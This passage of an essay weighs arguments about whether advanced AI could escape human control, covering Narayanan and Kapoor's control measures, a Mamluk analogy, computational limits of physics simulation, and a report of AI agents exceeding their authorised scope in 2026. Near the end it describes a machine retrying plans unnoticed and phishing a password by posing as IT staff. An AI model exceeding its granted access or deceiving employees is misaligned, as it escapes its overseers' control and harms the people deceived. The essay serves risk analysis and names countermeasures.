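In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods that engineers already use in other fields, such as giving a program access only to what it needs, monitoring it, and installing fail-safes that stop it when something goes wrong. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of this kind of supervision. They also think chess is a misleading example, because few real tasks expose human limitations as much as chess does. They predict, for instance, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections.

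History gives them some support. In 1250 the Mamluks, slave soldiers whom Egypt's sultans had bought and trained, took the throne from the ruling dynasty. They didn't need to be more intelligent than the sultans, because they had the weapons. But the sultans had armed them because they fought so well, and that kind of incentive is the weak point in step 3. A company that tightly restricts its AI may lose customers to one that doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulation can strengthen the incentive to control it. This answer works best when the mistakes are frequent and visible, because a system that fails only once in ten years may look safe enough to put in charge of almost anything.

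Step 2 is also open to doubt, because intelligence can be a means of getting power. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power and that progress may run into bottlenecks, but adds that humans have far surpassed chimpanzees despite the many limitations of human intelligence. A more direct example is the AI agents that exceeded their authorised scope in the summer of 2026 and reached systems that nobody had meant them to reach. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this was a failure of ordinary computer security, which people can improve. That's true, but it still means that a machine can end up with more power than people gave it.

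### Knowing the laws is not enough

A machine also can't do something merely because it knows the relevant physics. Physicists have had the equation that describes the electrons in a crystal since 1926, but they can hardly ever solve it exactly. The smallest chemical unit of table salt, one sodium atom and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. If each of them could be at any of 10 points in each of three directions, it would have 1,000 possible positions, and a full description would need a number for every combination:

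1,000²⁸ = 10⁸⁴

The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A computer with 1,000 times as much memory could handle exactly one more electron.

Physicists use approximations instead, and these have costs of their own. Suppose they want to know a crystal's band gap, a range of energies its electrons can't have, which determines such things as the colour of an LED. With one common method, the time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and with a more accurate one it grows with the fourth power. If the first takes a minute for 100 electrons and the second takes 100 minutes, the times are:

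| Electrons | Quicker method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

The quicker method often gives half the true band gap or less, and in one published test the more accurate method was still off by about 8% for diamond. A computer 1,000 times as fast could handle only 10 times as many electrons with the quicker method, and fewer than 6 times as many with the more accurate one.

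This is a good reason to doubt stories in which a machine designs a new technology by thought alone and it works the first time. If a plan needs five untested inventions and each has an even chance of working, the plan has a 1 in 32 chance of working. But a machine that could try again without anyone noticing would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 22 attempts. It might also find a shortcut. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold accurately predicts the shapes of many proteins without solving the equation for their electrons, because it learned from shapes people had already measured.

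Unpredictable systems set similar limits. No one can forecast the weather months ahead, for example, but people build houses that are comfortable in any weather, and a machine could likewise choose plans that don't depend on a forecast.

The laws of physics don't contain particular facts either. A machine that knew all of them would have one chance in about 800,000 trillion of guessing a random password of ten letters and digits. It might have a better chance of getting the password by writing to the employee who knows it and pretending to be from the IT department. People can guard against that without being cleverer than the machine, by requiring a second employee to approve each login from a separate device.
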